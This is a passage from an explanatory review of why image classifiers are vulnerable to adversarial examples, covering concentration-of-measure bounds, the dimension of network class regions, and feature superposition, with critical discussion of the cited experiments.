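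*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the geometric argument from special shapes, such as spheres and cubes, to any space that is "concentrated", meaning that most points are close to every set with at least half the probability. If a classifier errs on 1% of inputs, concentration implies that at least half of all inputs are fairly close to an error. Applying it again to that half shows that almost all inputs are. If the $n$ parts of an input vary independently, the attacker needs to change only about $\sqrt{n}$ of them.

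The same reasoning extends to poisoning attacks by treating a whole training set as a single point. Replacing roughly $\sqrt{m}$ of $m$ training examples with other, correctly labelled ones can make a learner fail on a chosen test input, provided it already had a small chance of failing there. For 50,000 images, $\sqrt{m}$ is about 224, though the theorem omits constant and logarithmic factors.

### Do photographs meet the assumptions?

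The bounds for the cube require a class to be spread out, and classes of photographs may not be. If every value in a class of CIFAR-10 images stayed within half of its possible range, the class would fill only $2^{-3072}$ of the space, and $U$ would be about $10^{925}$. The bound would then guarantee nothing for budgets below about 18, which is nearly the distance between two random noise images. The usual $L_2$ budget is 0.5. Real photographs are far more restricted than in this example, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar.

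If photographs lie on a thin surface within the space, their density is infinite and the bound gives no information. Shafahi and colleagues suggest thickening the surface by adding a little random noise to each image. This makes $U$ finite, but it may still be enormous.

They also found that the number of pixels does not by itself determine how easily a classifier can be fooled. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones, and proved that doubling the width and height exactly doubles the $L_2$ perturbation needed to fool the most robust possible classifier. The enlarged digits also have twice the $L_2$ norm, so the perturbation needed is the same size relative to the image. This agrees with Tanay and Griffin's experiment on enlarged digits. Ordinary networks did become easier to fool on the larger digits, which must therefore be due to a flaw in their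 training.

Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were much easier to fool than networks trained on MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, with or without adversarial training, even though the images have about the same number of values (3,072 against 3,136). Shafahi's team think this is because photographs vary in more complex ways, so each class is more spread out. That is plausible, but CIFAR-10 is also harder to learn, and the comparison doesn't show whether the difference comes from that or from a limit the data would impose on any classifier.

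Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replaced the density assumption with one about how images arise. They assume that a smooth function $g$ turns a list of $d$ normally distributed numbers into an image, much as an image generator does. If $g$ never stretches a distance by more than a factor $L$, and no class contains more than half the images, the share of images with a different label within distance $\eta$ is at least

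$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\, e^{-\eta^2 / (2L^2)}.$$

At $\eta = 2L$ this is 83%. After rescaling, a typical image has length about $\sqrt{d}$, so the change is small relative to the image when $d$ is large and $L$ is not. They also proved that two classifiers that nearly always agree share adversarial perturbations for most images, which would explain transfer.

Both bounds hold for every classifier, including a person sorting photographs into cats and dogs. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if human vision is robust to small changes, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with many independent inputs. This conclusion seems right, because it is hard to believe that most photographs of dogs have a faint alteration that would make people see a cat. CIFAR-10 images from different classes are also far enough apart that some function labels all of them correctly after any change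 within the usual budget. Measured human robustness is still only an upper bound, because nobody can compute gradients for a person, and the paired-photograph experiments did find a slight sensitivity.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, likewise concludes that the sphere bound probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. But the theorems show how small a set of errors can be while still lying close to almost every point.

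### The region a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues also blame high dimension, but of the network's classes rather than of the data. For a class $c$, they collect every possible image to which the network gives that class with more than 90% confidence:

$$\{\, x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9 \,\}.$$

They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. It includes photographs of cats, but also any noise pattern that the network confidently labels "cat". To sample from it, the team start with an image of pure noise, follow the gradient that raises the probability of "cat", and clip the values to the valid range after each step. They stop when the confidence passes 90%.

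They then measure in how many directions the samples vary. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_j$ along the samples' principal directions:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

If the samples vary equally in two directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 2. If the variances in those two directions are instead 1 and 0.1, the ratio is 1.2.

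The other measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the second-nearest neighbour is more than $t$ times as far away as the nearest with probability $t^{-d}$. The probability that it is more than twice as far away is a quarter in two dimensions and about one in a million in 20 dimensions. For large $d$, this method needs an impossible number of samples, so its dimension estimates for networks are lower bounds.

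| Images | Values per image | Participation ratio | Neighbour method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Region of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Regions of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | at least 150 |
| Photographs of one kind of scene | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 |
| Region of CLIP for one kind of scene | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

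CLIP is a model that matches images with captions, so here the region contains the images whose similarity to a caption is at least 0.6. A nonsense caption made of random letters gave a region of about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom", and the samples for both captions looked like noise. But real photographs usually score about 0.3 against a short caption, so most would lie outside the region.

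The team repeated the measurement on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. Networks with higher robust accuracy had regions of lower dimension, and random noise was further from those regions. A network with 43% robust accuracy still had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class, and its samples looked like noise. A network with 71% robust accuracy had ratios of 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses, and some of the samples for those classes were recognisable animals. The same pattern appeared on ImageNet.

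To explain why dimension should matter, Salvatore and colleagues model the region as an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions in a space of $D$. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\; \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The first term is the distance in directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Each such direction adds 1/6, the expected squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The second term is the distance that remains if the ellipsoid is too short in its own directions.

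In their example the semi-axes are between 6 and 30 long, so $R$ is about 19. For a 20-dimensional ellipsoid in the space of CIFAR-10 images, the first term is $3052/6 \approx 509$ and the second is zero. The distance is therefore about 22.6, about the same as between two random images. For an ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions, the team give a squared distance of about 50, although the formula with these axes gives about 11. Either way the distance is at least 3.3, and a perturbation within the $8/255$ budget can be at most 1.74 long. In this model, the region's high dimension brings it much closer, but not close enough for a standard attack to reach, so its size and shape must matter too.

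### What the dimension measures

Strictly speaking, each of these regions has all 3,072 dimensions. Confidence changes continuously, so if an image has 95% confidence, a small enough change to any of its values leaves it above 90%. The team instead measured how widely its samples spread, which depends on how it drew them.

Starting from noise could easily inflate the participation ratio. A million images of pure noise have a ratio of about 3,063 (slightly below 3,072 because the sample is finite), which is almost the same as the result for the ordinary network. If a tiny step takes a noise image into the "cat" region, the end point is still nearly all noise, so the ratio mostly reflects the starting images. Photographs of dogs with a small adversarial perturbation towards "cat" are in the same region, but a sample of only these would have a ratio about as low as that of ordinary photographs.

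This also means that the team's predictions about dimension and distance are not independent. A short distance from noise to the region almost guarantees a high measured dimension.

The finding about distance is better supported. When the team started from photographs of other classes instead of noise, the distances to the "truck" region were slightly shorter, but the networks ranked in much the same order. And since the samples for every network started from the same kind of noise, the low figures for robust networks reflect a real difference. The robust networks' samples had moved much further from noise and contained more of the broad, smooth variation found in photographs.

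The fixed 90% threshold is also a problem, because robust networks typically assign only 60 to 70% confidence to test images they label correctly, so the region above the threshold leaves out many ordinary photographs. Halving all of a network's logits would shrink the region without changing any label or the robust accuracy. Some of the correlation could therefore come from robust networks being less confident.

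The correlation also doesn't show that lower dimension causes robustness. Nobody trained these networks to have low-dimensional regions, so adversarial training could make networks robust in some other way and shrink the regions as a side effect. Sampling was harder for robust networks. It often needed added noise or momentum, and it failed for one class in each of two networks, including the 2024 record model.

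A better test would change the geometry directly. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, although they work on hidden layers rather than the input space. They train one layer at a time and keep the distances between classes in a set proportion to the distances within them. Their networks lost accuracy more slowly under attack than an ordinarily trained one. However, they were tested only against FGSM and random noise on small greyscale images, and many defences that passed similar tests later failed.

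### More features than dimensions

A hidden layer with $m$ units represents an image as $m$ numbers, or a point in $m$-dimensional space. Researchers often find that a feature, such as "contains fur", corresponds to a direction in this space. If a layer represents more than $m$ features this way, which is called superposition, their directions can't all be perpendicular. Superposition works because most features are absent from most images, so few interfere with each other at once.

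Suppose feature $i$ has direction $v_i$, of length 1, and is present with strength $a_i$. When the network reads feature $j$, it gets

$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

Overlaps with other features add up to interference. Suppose 100 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1. An ordinary photograph might contain three of them at full strength, which adds at most 0.3 to the "cat" reading, and the network can learn to ignore anything below 0.4. An attacker who raises all 100 by just 0.05 adds 0.5, which is above that threshold. This is the linearity argument, that many small changes add up, applied to features inside the network.

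Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in a toy model that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. The model compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and is trained to reconstruct them. When each feature is usually absent, the model stores more than 20 features. Gorton and Lewis could therefore control superposition by varying how often features were present, from always to 10% of the time across 30 models. The attack could change the input by up to 10% of its average length, and they measured the damage as reconstruction error.

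Models with more superposition were more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where the model stores features in pairs that point in opposite directions. Adversarial training also reduced superposition. The trained models stored fewer features, and an ordinary model had about twice as much interference as a robust one. But the robust models resisted attacks better than their level of superposition predicted, so the amount of superposition can't be the whole explanation even in these models. Making features rarer also changes the data, although Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have made the models look more robust.

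Nobody yet knows how to set the amount of superposition in a real image classifier, so researchers can test whether changing robustness affects superposition, but not the reverse. Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with different perturbation budgets. They couldn't measure superposition directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the networks' hidden layers. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's values from a few active features out of a large dictionary, which should be harder when many features overlap. The reconstruction error was smaller for more robust networks.

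Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of another reason for this result. But robust networks may discard fine detail, which would make their hidden layers simpler and easier to rebuild whether or not features overlap.

In the last stage of the network, ordinary images activated 126 autoencoder features on average, and PGD examples activated 351. This increase is what one would expect if the attack works by activating many features at once, but the autoencoders may also simply activate more features on unfamiliar inputs. FGSM examples activated only 128, although FGSM fools ordinary networks too.

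### Arrangements that networks share

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used a toy classifier in which the true label is always known. The inputs come in $k$ groups, and the correct class is the group with the largest sum. The network passes the inputs through $m$ hidden units, which forces superposition when $m$ is less than $k$. The team counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

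With as many hidden units as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer, robust accuracy fell steadily:

| Hidden units | One class per unit | Two classes per unit | Three classes per unit | Four classes per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

In this model, the best $L_2$ attack from class $j$ to class $k$ is proportional to $W^\top(w_k - w_j)$, where $W$ maps inputs to hidden units and $w_k$ is the readout direction for class $k$. PGD found perturbations whose cosine similarity to this one was 0.92 to 0.97. This match is weak evidence for the superposition explanation because the network is linear and the formula is its gradient, so a gradient attack would find this perturbation with or without superposition.

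The experiment on transfer is more informative. If one network's hidden space is a rotated copy of another's, with rotation matrix $Q$, the two have the same best attack, because

$$(QW)^\top Q(w_k - w_j) = W^\top(w_k - w_j).$$

Networks that arrange their features alike should therefore share adversarial examples, and the team found that correlations in the data can produce similar arrangements. The team trained networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data. When all inputs varied independently, each network arranged its features differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs tended to occur in pairs, 33% transferred. When every class tended to occur with its neighbours in a ring, the networks all learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred.

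The team then narrowed the last layer before the output in vision transformers, a common kind of image classifier. On CIFAR-10 with only two units in that layer, the overlaps between class directions predicted well how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target (a correlation of 0.89). With ten units, one per class, the correlation was only 0.16.

But widening this layer hardly made the networks more robust. At $2/255$, accuracy under attack was 11.5% with two units and 13.8% with ten, while clean accuracy rose from 58% to 89%. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that the vulnerability doesn't come from a general lack of capacity. The result also suggests that overlap in the last layer is not the main cause, since removing most of it left the networks almost as easy to fool. Superposition in earlier layers could still be responsible.

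Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 arranged the classes similarly in the last layer, with cats close to dogs, for example. When training started from a network already trained on millions of other photographs, accuracy was close to 100% and the classes took a different order each time. A shared order in the last layer therefore can't explain why adversarial examples transfer between these pretrained classifiers.

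### Where the explanations conflict

The concentration theorems attribute the limit on robustness to the data, so no training method could exceed it. Salvatore and colleagues attribute the problem to the network, so better training should help. Robust accuracy on the same CIFAR-10 test images has risen from zero to over 73%, so ordinary networks were far below any limit set by the data. The data may still rule out perfect robustness.

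Superposition and large class regions are compatible. If a network computes its "cat" score from many overlapping features, many different noise patterns could raise that score, and the network would confidently classify a large region of input space as "cat". Adversarial training seems to reduce both superposition and the size of class regions, but nobody has yet shown that one causes the other.

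The clearest conflict is between superposition and non-robust features. Gorton and Lewis think that a perturbation towards "deer" activates a mixture of features that happen to overlap with the network's deer features, and that a new network can learn about deer from this mixture. This would explain the relabelled-dataset experiment only if the new network arranges its features similarly. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the perturbation contains patterns that occur in photographs of deer. Reducing the overlap in a real network, while keeping the data and training the same, would help decide between the two explanations. The network should become robust if superposition is the main cause, and stay vulnerable if it relies on fragile patterns in the data.

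Each mechanism can produce adversarial examples by itself in a simple model. The two-feature classifier of Ilyas and colleagues has room for both features but is still fragile, because its best predictor is easy to reverse. In the toy classifier of Stevinson and colleagues, every input is valid evidence for its class, and the errors come only from representing too many classes with too few units. Superposition can't be necessary, because linear classifiers with two classes, decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods also have adversarial examples, and they have no hidden features to overlap. How much superposition contributes in large image classifiers is still unknown.
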